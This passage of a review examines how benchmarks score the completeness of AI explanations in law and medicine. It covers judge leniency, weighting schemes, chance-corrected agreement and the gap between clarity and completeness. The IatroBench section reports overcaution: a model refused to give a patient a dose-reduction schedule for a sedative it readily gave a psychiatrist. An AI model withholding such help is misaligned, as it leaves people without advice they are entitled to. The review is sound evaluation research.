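Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed little sign of favoring itself as a judge. On CUAD, it scored its own explanations 0.5 points higher for completeness than GPT-4o-mini's, the same lead that GPT-4o gave them. Roy Choudhury and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash was particularly strict with GPT-4o-mini's explanations, but the averages don't support this. It scored GPT-4o-mini's explanations 0.6 points lower for completeness than GPT-4o did, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 0.7 points lower.

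The filter probably raised the scores. Its instructions were to reject conflicts within a contract that "would require legal expertise to identify," and conflicts with the law that were not obvious or needed legal interpretation. The remaining flaws should therefore have been the easy ones. That makes the low scores more striking, but it also means CLAUSE doesn't test the subtle problems that people hire lawyers to find. Excluding the flaws that models failed to locate probably raised the scores too, since those flaws were presumably harder to explain.

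The figures for the human review are inconsistent. Roy Choudhury and colleagues say that reviewers checked 25% of the flaws, or 13,275, but that is 55% of the 23,955 flaws left after filtering. A quarter would be about 5,989. The 13,275 would be a quarter of 53,100, which might be the total before filtering. But in that case, the reviewers accepted nearly everything they checked from a set that the filter cut by more than half. The discrepancy can't have changed any model's score, but it weakens the best evidence that the flaws are genuine.

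### The researchers' defense

Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge and defend most of these choices. They argue that automation made it feasible to create thousands of flaws, and that other researchers can add more complex ones by hand. They used two judges to control for bias, and they report that both ranked the models in the same order. They say the reviewers' acceptance rate gives high confidence in the collection.

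The judges' agreement on rankings is useful for comparing how well models explain flaws. It doesn't show that either judge's scores are at the right level, because both judges used the same references, and a bad reference would lower the scores from both. The researchers are also inconsistent about how far the judges differed. They mention "slight variations" in discussing the study's limitations, but report elsewhere that Gemini's scores for completeness and accuracy were often 0.5 to 1.0 points lower. By comparison, the best and worst models on CUAD differ by only 0.5 to 0.7 points in completeness.

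All four tested models are long superseded. The version of GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and CLAUSE presents its results as a baseline for late 2025, using general-purpose models without extra legal training. We can't infer from these scores how large the gap is in the models people use in December 2026.

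## How completeness is scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

The two judges in the CLAUSE study read the same explanations, but one found a gap between clarity and completeness scores that was about a point wider than the other did. Researchers have several ways to score how much of what matters an explanation includes, and the same explanation can score well on one and badly on another.

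### Rating the whole explanation

The simplest method is to have a grader read the explanation and pick a number. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o turned lists of the features behind another program's predictions, such as the floor area that raised the predicted price of a house, into short narratives, then graded them under a separate prompt. A narrative scored 2 if it gave every feature with its value and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. It scored 1 if it mentioned every feature but left out a value or direction. It scored 0 if any feature was missing, so a narrative with nine of ten features scored the same as one with none.

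At first the researchers asked the grader only how completely the narrative described the list, and it often overlooked missing features. It did better once they told it to write out the features and check them one by one. With the final prompt, the grader matched human labels on 48 of 50 narratives, but the researchers had adjusted the prompt until it did well on those same 50. When they later graded new narratives, they suspected that some low completeness scores for predictions about infected PDF files were the grader's mistakes.

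This was also close to the easiest case for grading completeness, because the prompt listed everything the narrative should cover. Grading an explanation of an overtime clause would first require a lawyer to write such a list.

### Weighting the points

Once there is a list, a grader can give each point a weight for its importance and calculate:

> completeness = total weight of the points present ÷ total weight of all the points

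With equal weights, this is the simple count that gave the short explanation of the overtime clause 0.8 out of 5.

Suppose the personnel manager gets two other answers, also invented for illustration. The first, a warning, says that the new wording makes overtime discretionary, that this conflicts with the Fair Labor Standards Act, and that employees cannot waive their right to overtime. The second, a briefing, also says that overtime becomes discretionary, then describes whom federal overtime law covers, whom it exempts and what underpayment costs. It doesn't mention the conflict with that law or that employees can't waive their right.

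| Point | Equal weights | Weights for warehouse staff | Weights for a sales force | In the warning? | In the briefing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime becomes discretionary | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict with the Act | 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Whom the Act covers | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Whom the Act exempts | 1 | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Employees cannot waive the right | 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
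| Cost of underpayment | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Score of the warning** | 50% | 70% | 50% | | |
| **Score of the briefing** | 67% | 40% | 57% | | |

The briefing scores higher if all points count equally. It scores clearly lower if the contract is for hourly warehouse staff, but higher for a company with a traveling sales force, because the exemption for outside salespeople matters far more there.

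Even for that company, the briefing's score is too high. The company's other employees may still be entitled to overtime, and the manager could issue the clause to them without learning that it conflicts with federal law. Any average can be too high in this way, because enough background can offset a missing decisive point. A grader can avoid this by recording separately whether the explanation omits anything material.

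Someone also has to choose the weights. For *Pub-LawBench*, a set of tests for legal help aimed at the general public, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried several sets of weights for a legal reliability score and compared the results with experts' judgments. They settled on counting citations and logic twice as heavily as terminology. For coverage, though, they count all points equally, because they say laypeople can be confused by the omission of a point that seems minor. That may be true, but equal weighting makes the exemption for outside salespeople count as much as the conflict with the Act, even when the workplace is a warehouse.

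### Counting claims

A researcher with thousands of answers can't ask a lawyer to write a list for each. Zheng and colleagues have GPT-4o break a reference answer into separate key points and check which of them the model's answer contains. Coverage is the number of key points found divided by the total, which is the formula above with every weight set to 1.

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, score answers without a reference answer. They interviewed four lawyers about how they review a colleague's work, and found that lawyers tend to break an answer into assertions and check each one against the contract. LeMAJ imitates this with a model judge, which splits the answer into "Legal Data Points," each containing one piece of information, and tags them as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. The judge then reads the contract for anything important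 that the answer left out and adds those points with the tag "missing." Completeness, which they call recall, is the number of correct points divided by the total number of correct and missing points.

In one of their examples, the question is about a contract's payment terms. The answer contains two correct points and an irrelevant one, but doesn't mention that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. Its completeness is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%.

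Lawyers, rather than a model judge, tagged a larger set of model answers about contracts this way. They marked 901 points as correct, 24 as incorrect and 857 as missing, so the answers were about 97% accurate but only 51% complete. The models date from 2024.

This doesn't mean that half of what mattered was missing, because the tag can be applied loosely. One question was about the parties to an eyewear contract. The answer named the parties and the people who signed for them. The lawyer marked one point as missing, that the same parties had signed an addendum on various dates in March 1997. The model judge added three more, including that one party could not transfer the contract without consent. The answer was 67% complete according to the lawyer and 33% according to the judge. A reader who only wanted to know the parties would probably not act differently after learning any of the four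 missing points.

The number of points a judge marks as missing can also depend heavily on its prompt. The lawyers found 857 points missing from the answers. Anthropic's small Haiku model marked 445 with one prompt and 74 with another, which would make the same answers 73% and 96% complete. The larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers 50% complete, almost exactly the lawyers' figure, but it was much less reliable on individual answers. Its relevance score, which combines completeness with a penalty for irrelevant points, had a correlation of only 0.37 with the lawyers' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

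### Counting legal factors

Researchers can avoid disputes about what belongs on the list by supplying it themselves. In May 2025, Zhang, Gray and colleagues did this with US trade secret cases in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*. They described each case by its "factors," recurring facts that favor one side, such as an agreement not to disclose the secret. Eight models each received the factors of a current case and two precedents, and had to write an argument for the plaintiff, a reply for the defendant and a rebuttal. GPT-4.1 then recorded which factors each argument attributed to each case.

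Factor utilization is the number of factors the argument correctly mentions divided by the total number of factors in all three cases. In the standard test, GPT-4o used 85% of the factors and GPT-4o-mini only 42%. Both scored about 97% or higher for not inventing factors, so a reader who saw only that score would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

The score for not inventing factors also favors models that write little, because Zhang and colleagues divide the number of invented factors by the number of available factors. A model that mentioned nothing would score 100%. GPT-4o-mini's invented factors equaled 3% of the available factors, but nearly 7% of the factors it mentioned.

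Some omissions clearly weakened the arguments. For example, Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, compared the current case with a precedent that the plaintiff had won, but left out a factor that favored the plaintiff in both, even though shared factors are the reason for citing a precedent. However, the formula counts every factor equally, and a good advocate might leave some out, so a score of 100% isn't necessarily the right target.

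### Rubrics without a coverage score

Some well-designed rubrics don't measure coverage. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) created one for explanations of multiple-choice answers, along with CUBE, a collection of 26,000 explanations by people and six models. They found that earlier researchers had used both clarity and completeness, but they included neither. They dropped clarity because the definitions they found were too vague.

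The graders rated few explanations as bad. Of the bad ones written by models, 97% of those from open models and 99% of those from closed models failed for lack of conciseness. The tasks were very different from those on which models were found to say too little, which may explain the apparent contradiction. The questions tested common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading, and the reader already had the passage and the possible answers, so repeating them added nothing. In one of the rubric's examples of acceptable concision, the only explanation is that an answer is correct "because it accurately reflects the sequence of events." That might be enough for a reader who has just read about the events. But a legal explanation could satisfy the same rubric without mentioning the statute that decides the case.

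*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) is a system that predicts and explains the outcomes of Indian appeals. Three practicing advocates rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity, linking (how well the explanation connects the facts to the outcome) and usefulness. GPT-4o mini did best, with 4.57 for clarity, 4.96 for linking and 4.37 for usefulness.

Usefulness is the closest of these to completeness. Under the guidelines, an explanation rated 3 for usefulness "may miss key points," but one rated 3 for clarity may also lack "sufficient detail." A missing point can therefore lower both scores, so the small difference between 4.57 and 4.37 doesn't show that the explanations were almost as complete as they were clear.

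### Testing judges against experts

*GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model judges could replace lawyers in grading answers to Greek bar exam questions. Each answer gets separate scores from 1 to 10 for its grasp of the facts, the legal articles it cites and its analysis. Two licensed lawyers graded five models' answers to each of 87 questions.

Seven models then graded the same answers in two ways. In the simple version, each model received the official solution and a description of the three scores. In the other, it also received lawyers' highlights of the passages that mattered for each score and the essential words within them. Highlighting these without assigning points is much quicker than writing a weighted checklist.

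To compare judges with lawyers, the researchers used "soft pairwise accuracy." For every pair of models, they calculated how strong the evidence was that one was better than the other, on a scale from 0 to 1, once from the lawyers' scores and once from the judge's. The judge's accuracy for that pair is 1 minus the difference between the two figures, so figures of 0.05 and 0.25 give 0.80. The judge's final score is the average over all pairs.

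The highlighting raised GPT-4.1-mini's result from 0.72 to 0.86. The two lawyers scored 0.85 against each other, so this judge ranked models about as well as a lawyer. But other judges couldn't use the highlighting, which lowered the result of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 0.82 to 0.75 and that of the tiny GPT-4.1-nano from 0.54 to 0.37.

A good result on this test, like the agreement between the two CLAUSE judges, is evidence only about how models compare. A judge that took two points off every answer would have the same soft pairwise accuracy, because the differences between models would not change.

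Correlation also fails to show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with experts' on 100 responses and found correlations of at least 0.92, which they take as confirmation that the judge is reliable. Yet GPT-4o's average was about 15% higher than the experts' on every measure they list. For the key points in defense documents, it was 2.35 against the experts' 2.03. This hardly matters for ranking models, but it can widen the measured gap between clarity and completeness. If experts would give 4.0 for clarity and 2.0 for completeness, a judge that scores 15% higher would give 4.6 and 2.3, a gap of 2.3 instead of 2.0.

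Exact matches can mislead too. Enguehard and colleagues tested two ready-made judges that gave almost every answer a nearly perfect score for relevance. On a public set of contract questions, these judges matched the lawyers' ratings 45% and 41% of the time, compared with 35% for LeMAJ. They matched more often because about 48% of the answers deserved full marks. Their scores had almost no correlation, or a slightly negative one, with the lawyers' ratings.

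### Agreement beyond chance

The same problem arises when researchers compare two human graders. If almost every explanation is complete, two people who say "complete" every time will almost always be right, and will always agree, without reading a word. Statisticians therefore correct agreement for chance. The most common correction for two graders is Cohen's kappa:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

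Suppose two lawyers each read 100 explanations and decide whether they are complete. They agree on 90 in both of the following cases.

| | Even mix | Nearly all complete |
|---|---|---|
| Both say complete | 45 | 90 |
| Both say incomplete | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first says complete | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says complete | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
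| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

With the even mix, each lawyer says "complete" half the time. Two people answering that way at random would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the explanations, so 90% agreement is impressive. In the other case, each lawyer says "complete" 95% of the time. Random answers would then agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the explanations, slightly more than the lawyers' 90%.

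The lawyers nearly always agreed, but kappa is low because they never agreed that a particular explanation was incomplete. Each flagged five, with no overlap. The ratings therefore provide no evidence that the lawyers can identify incomplete explanations consistently, but the sample contained too few candidates to show that they can't. A better test would include more incomplete explanations.

Enguehard and colleagues' agreement figures do not appear to be corrected for chance. When lawyers tagged separate points instead of rating whole answers, their agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%. Much of that agreement could be chance, because answers in this study were typically fully correct more than 90% of the time. If each lawyer gave full marks to 90% of answers, they would agree on at least 81% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be no higher than (0.88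 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 0.37. Tagging separate points barely changed agreement on relevance, which includes whether anything is missing. It rose from 53% to 54%.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more graders. Nair and Anish report values between 0.63 and 0.70 for their advocates. The standard version counts scores of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 5, so it probably understates how closely the advocates agreed.

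Krippendorff's alpha can account for the size of disagreements. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If the average squared difference is 1 between two lawyers' scores for the same answer and 4 between scores paired at random, alpha is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Chlapanis and colleagues' lawyers reached 0.74.

### What can distort the gap

Graders usually judge clarity from the text alone, but they judge completeness by comparing the text with a reference. An explanation can get full marks for clarity by avoiding mistakes, but for completeness it has to match what someone else chose to write. If a lawyer wrote the reference, a second lawyer who hadn't seen it would probably miss some of its points too. Some of the gap between the two scores could therefore appear in anyone's explanations, including an expert's.

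The two scales may also differ in harshness. In Zytek and colleagues' system, completeness and conciseness each contribute up to 4 points to the total. A narrative that omits one feature out of ten gets 0 for completeness, but one that runs 10% over the length limit still gets 3.6 for conciseness, so the difference between the two scores would mean little. Similarly, a grader might give any decent prose 4 out of 5 for clarity but give a 4 for completeness only to explanations that cover nearly everything.

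A good impression on one criterion can raise the scores on others, which psychologists call the halo effect. A grader who likes a fluent explanation may assume it is also thorough. This would make the measured gap between clarity and completeness smaller than the real one, so the halo effect could hide a real gap, though it can't be the reason for a large measured gap. The risk is greatest when the same grader gives all the scores at once and has no list of points to check.

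Adding a sentence can never lower a score that only counts the points present. A model that writes three pages will usually cover more than one that writes a paragraph, even if the reader can't find the important part. Comparing models' completeness without accounting for length may therefore just show which one writes more. LeMAJ partly corrects for this with a separate score, the number of correct points divided by the total number of correct and irrelevant points. In the payment example, adding the missing sentence about suspension would raise completeness from 67% to 100%. Adding six irrelevant clauses too would leave completeness at 100% but reduce the separate score to 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

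The reference may itself be incomplete, as in CLAUSE, where a citation counted only if it named the one law in the reference. A strict grader may mark a valid point that the reference lacks as irrelevant. A reference can also contain too much. When a model extracts the key points from a reference answer, as in Pub-LawBench, it can turn an incidental detail into a point that every other answer must contain. References go out of date too. Chlapanis and colleagues warn that later changes in the law may have invalidated some of their solutions, which reflect the law in the year of each exam.

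### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start by specifying who the explanation is for and what its purpose is. Before seeing any answers, at least two experts would then agree on a weighted list of points to cover and mark those that would be material omissions if left out. If an answer contained a valid point that wasn't on the list, they could add it and regrade every answer.

One group of people should score clarity and another should score completeness. Readers like those the explanation is for are the best graders of clarity, and they could also answer a few questions about what they had read. Experts would check completeness against the list, without knowing who or what had written each explanation. If a model judge took over some of the grading, the researchers would have to compare both its average scores and its rankings with the experts', using answers that had not been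 used to write its prompt. They would also report agreement between graders both as a percentage and corrected for chance.

Most importantly, the test should include explanations by human experts, written for the same reader and within the same length limit. Suppose the experts' explanations averaged 4.2 for clarity and 3.4 for completeness, while a model's averaged 4.4 and 2.0. The gap between clarity and completeness would be 0.8 points for the experts and 2.4 for the model, so only the 1.6-point difference could count as a weakness of the model.

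## The same gap in legal examinations, medicine and science summaries

Legal examiners mark style and substance separately, and in 2025 a Polish jury marked three language models this way. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered the models in that year's examination for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a tribunal that decides disputes over public contracts.

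### A Polish tribunal's entrance examination

In the written part, candidates have two hours to turn a description of a dispute into a reasoned judgment. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. All three could search a collection of statutes, commentary and past rulings, while human candidates had to rely on what they knew. A candidate needs at least 50 of the 100 points and no fundamental errors to pass, but every model scored below 50 and made at least one fundamental error.

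| The jury's scores | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Logic | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **Substance** | **90** | **30** | **23** | **5** |
| Legal terminology | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Vocabulary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
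| Style | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Language** | **10** | **7** | **7** | **3** |

GPT-4.1 earned 70% of the points for language but only 33% of those for substance. For Claude, the figures were 70% and 26%.

This resembles the gap between clarity and completeness but isn't quite the same. Each model got only one of the two points for clarity. The jury found the individual sentences simple but the reasoning hard to follow, because it lacked a logical structure. The two larger models were good at sounding like a tribunal. According to Karp and colleagues, even the jury thought at first glance that the judgments looked valid.

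The low scores for substance also combine omissions with errors and fabrication. GPT-4.1 gave no reasoning on the formal issues, and Bielik skipped several of the allegations and quoted articles from the case description without interpreting them. But GPT-4.1 also misidentified the legal issue, and Claude cited articles that don't exist. All of these failures could have contributed to the zeros for legal provisions, so we can't tell how many points the models lost by leaving things out. The published feedback isn't fully consistent either. It faults Claude for naming a one-member panel when the case needed three members, and GPT-4.1 for naming several members when the case needed one.

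Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, giving it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It awarded them 88, 90 and 85 points, whereas the jury had awarded 37, 30 and 8. It gave each model 28 out of 30 points for legal provisions. It also gave GPT-4.1 89% of the points for substance and 80% of those for language, reversing the gap in the jury's scores.

GPT-4o was also the more generous of the two judges in the CLAUSE study. Three judgments in Polish are too few to show that it overrated completeness there too, but they show that a lenient judge's scores can hide a gap that experts would find.

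### Missing precedents in Indian answers

Only lawyers who pass the Advocate-on-Record examination may file cases in India's Supreme Court. For *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) had three models answer three of the 2023 exam papers. Five lawyers with the qualification marked the models' answers and those of the top human candidate, without being told which were which. Some guessed from the style that they were reading AI-generated text.

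These are the averages of the five lawyers' marks.

| Paper | Top candidate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and procedure | 81.6 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 41.3 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72.4 | 72.0 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Leading cases | 74.4 | 62.4 | 45.5 | 51.2 |

A model's long legal answers don't always fall short of an expert's. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the top candidate on ethics. Juvekar and colleagues also describe its result on leading cases as a statistical tie, but only one of the five lawyers gave the two scripts equal marks. The other four gave Gemini 12 to 18 fewer marks.

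In their comments, the lawyers described two kinds of omission. Sometimes a model left out the controlling precedent. An answer about curative petitions, a last chance to challenge a final judgment of the Supreme Court, didn't mention *Rupa Ashok Hurra v. Ashok Hurra*, the case that governs them. In other answers, a model named a relevant case but didn't explain what it had to do with the question. A grader who checks only for the right citation would miss this second kind, although a reader who doesn't know the case learns almost nothing from its name.

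However, the lawyers also complained of long digressions, broad introductions and paragraphs where the examination calls for concise points, so these answers don't fit the pattern of clear but incomplete explanations. These faults arose partly because the prompts told the models to "be verbose" while keeping the marks for each question in mind. The marking scheme covered both language and legal content, but Juvekar and colleagues published only the total for each paper, so we can't calculate the gap between the language and content scores.

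The year's best candidate is also a high standard to compare the models with, because an ordinary successful candidate may have left out some of the same precedents.

### Vietnamese statutes in plain language

Examination answers are for experts, but *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) tested explanations for the public. It gave four models the text of 60 complex articles from Vietnam's penal, civil and land laws and asked them to explain each article in simple terms for a layperson, with a practical example. Each model did this twice per article, for a total of 480 explanations.

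Each of 253 people without legal expertise read 10 to 15 explanations and rated their readability from 1 to 5. Five law students rated accuracy on the same scale and classified the errors.

| Model | Readability | Accuracy | Core elements omitted | Exceptions omitted | Oversimplifications | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.55 | 3.78 | 31 | 22 | 48 | 168 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.78 | 4.71 | 28 | 19 | 22 | 196 |
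| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.41 | 4.65 | 21 | 23 | 3 | 141 |
| Grok-1 | 4.93 | 4.39 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 89 |

Readers found all four models' explanations easy to follow, but the students counted 80 omitted core elements, such as a condition or an obligation, and 85 omitted exceptions. They also recorded 73 oversimplifications, in which an explanation lost important legal detail. These three types make up 40% of the 594 errors. Most of the others were false statements, including 110 examples with a legally wrong conclusion, 98 misinterpretations and 71 fabrications.

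Each model had the full article in its prompt, including the rule and any exceptions stated there. Their omissions are therefore better evidence of incomplete explanation than those in CLAUSE, where the missing wording was sometimes impossible to recover.

Le argues that GPT-4o achieved its readability by oversimplifying. That may be true of particular explanations, but the comparison between models doesn't support a general trade-off between readability and completeness. Grok-1 was the most readable and omitted no core elements, though it omitted exceptions about as often as the others. Together, the four models omitted roughly one exception for every six explanations.

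Le's study doesn't show a gap between clarity and completeness either, because it doesn't report the components of its accuracy score separately. The score is a weighted average in which completeness counts for 30% and the clarity of the legal definition for 20%, so a clear explanation could partly make up for a missing condition. That may be why Claude 3 Opus had both the highest accuracy score and the most errors. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the graders were students rather than practicing lawyers.

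### Omitted and wrong medical advice

Medical researchers have gone further in separating what a model leaves out from what it gets wrong. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. A 2026 revision covers 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering.

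The researchers listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in all, and three doctors rated every action from 1 to 9. An answer should recommend any action rated 7 or higher, and leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. For a simple urinary tract infection, leaving out a first-line antibiotic would be an error of omission, while prescribing opioids for the pain would be an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated its potential harm as severe.

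Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how much of the appropriate advice each system gave, weighting mild, moderate and severe omissions at 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for four actions, and omitting one would be severe, another moderate, and the other two mild. The weights add up to 34. An answer that includes only the three less important actions scores 10 ÷ 34, or 29%, while an answer that includes only the most important one scores 24 ÷ 34, or 71%. This weighting largely prevents background detail from making up for a missing decisive point.

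Nearly every system scored lower on including the recommendations it should have made than on whether the recommendations it did make were appropriate. Nobody rated clarity, so the study compares completeness only with accuracy.

Some of the omissions may not have mattered to the intended reader. Many concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. A program based on Google's Gemini models matched the answers to the list, and it often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. But the program agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, so its matching wasn't simply unreliable.

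Some answers were complete by this standard. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose, contacting her oncologist, referring her urgently to an allergy specialist and warning her which symptoms needed emergency care. The grading program found no errors of either kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was also well organized, but it recommended giving the next infusion after preventive drugs. A reader without medical training could have followed either plan and would have had little reason to doubt Gemini's.

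Most research on incomplete explanations lacks a human comparison, but a randomized study tested 101 generalist doctors on the same cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' plans, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. The doctors often left out appropriate advice that GPT-5.4 had just given them. So omission isn't unique to language models, at least in this setting, although the doctors were generalists judged against a standard set by specialists.

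When Wu and colleagues prompted for complete recommendations in 200 or 500 words, the general-purpose models improved, but the clinical tools got worse.

A model may also leave out something that it would tell a different reader. For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wrote 60 medical scenarios in which a cautious answer could itself be dangerous, and scored harm from omissions from 0 to 4 and harm from wrong advice from 0 to 3. Claude Opus averaged 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for wrong advice. In one scenario, a patient had ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, and no doctor would renew the prescription for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about a similar patient, it gave one every time.

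It is debatable whether the answer given to the patient was incomplete. It warned about stopping suddenly, listed danger signs and suggested several ways to get an emergency prescription. Gringras's own reference answer says ten days is too short for a safe full reduction. But the patient had already said that the family doctor, one of the suggested sources of a prescription, was not an option.

The graders disagreed in a similar way. Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol, found harmful omissions in 551 answers, and Gemini 3 Flash found none in 87% of those. Gringras attributes this to Gemini's shorter rubric, which is fairly lenient toward refusals that direct the patient to practical help. Two doctors who used that rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as with each other, or better. The number of harmful omissions therefore depends heavily on whether an answer has to contain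 the information or only a workable way to get help. The scenarios are deliberately unusual, so they don't show how often models withhold advice in ordinary conversations.

### Completeness as a separate score in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the closest medical counterpart to CLAUSE's separate scores. Doctors wrote the criteria for grading the next reply in each of its 5,000 health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports 48,562 criteria. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness or instruction following. A reply is complete if it includes "all safety-relevant and necessary information."

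Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the total for the criteria that apply to it, divided by the most it could have earned, with negative results raised to zero. In an example from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a doctor asks about a patient with hemophilia who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The reply sensibly recommended intravenous fluids, which earned 7 points. It didn't tell the doctor to call for emergency help, so it missed out on 10 points and lost another 10. It also missed out on 8 points by not specifying a dose of clotting factor. The total is 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which becomes zero.

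Ravichandran and colleagues at Synduct tested their company's medical assistant, DR. INFO, on the 1,000 hardest conversations. In results updated in February 2026, they reported scores of 0.75 for communication, 0.73 for accuracy and 0.58 for completeness. The gap between communication and completeness would be about 0.9 points on CLAUSE's scale of 0 to 5, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 in the contract study.

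That comparison is only rough. The company was testing its own product, and HealthBench's criteria for communication may be less demanding than those for completeness. The categories also overlap a little. In another of the examples, a criterion for completeness requires an emergency referral to appear "early and clearly," so a reply could lose points for mentioning the referral late or unclearly as well as for leaving it out.

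Still, this system searches medical sources before it answers, and completeness was its weakest category. Context awareness, which includes asking for missing information, was second weakest at 0.62.

### Missing limits in science summaries

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines a narrower kind of omission, in which a summary drops the limits on a finding. For example, a paper might report that a drug reduced pain among the patients in one trial. If a summary says that the drug reduces pain, it makes a claim about patients in general.

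Researchers compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the papers did. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of the human summaries had overgeneralized, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would have, which is less than three times as often.

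Models were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralize when instructed to avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, which is a reason not to assume that such omissions disappear as models improve.

These cases lie on the border between omission and error. A summary that correctly describes the trial but doesn't mention that it excluded older people is accurate but incomplete. If the summary says the drug works for everyone, it is inaccurate, even if the model only deleted a few words. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad the conclusions were, not how clear the summaries were or how much else they left out.

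### Results for newer models

Researchers have tested more recent models on medical advice, but the results don't show whether the gap between clarity and completeness has narrowed. The studies typically score completeness but not clarity, or combine one of them with something else. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), for example, covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scores completeness separately from accuracy, clinical usefulness and the quality and verifiability of sources, but doesn't score clarity. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) combines clarity and informativeness in its score for conversational quality, so a missing warning could lower that score even if the answer is clear.

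Overall scores on HealthBench's hardest conversations haven't risen steadily. Ravichandran and colleagues list 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.40 for GPT-5.1 and 0.42 for GPT-5.2, all far above the 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each score combines all five categories, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to completeness.

There is some evidence about which points remain difficult. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and tested 18 models. The models were weakest on context awareness and criteria specific to Japanese care, and those that communicated best weren't necessarily those with the best medical knowledge. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Ismail and others in which models failed most often on the criteria that clinicians had weighted most heavily, which suggests the omissions aren't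 confined to minor details. Neither result compares successive generations of models, so we can't say that the problem has moved from easy points to hard ones.

The Japanese study also shows how a poor reference can make answers seem to omit things they should include. When the researchers graded the same answers against a simple translation of the original criteria, the verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria they had modified. Random variation between gradings accounted for changes in about 7.3%. Under the translated criteria, some answers lost credit for advice that was right in Japan.

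*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is the most demanding recent test. A model conducts a whole online consultation with a simulated patient, who might ask whether postponing a scan is safe and later object to the radiation. *TeleMedBench* grades the final care plan for both omitted care and wrong recommendations. It separately grades the conversation and how well the model uses tools to record orders and referrals. On the main set of 579 cases, the best system passed all three parts in only 23.4% of consultations.

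That figure is a poor measure of incomplete advice, because tool failures lowered the results of several of the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 was among the leaders on the care plan but often failed on tool use.

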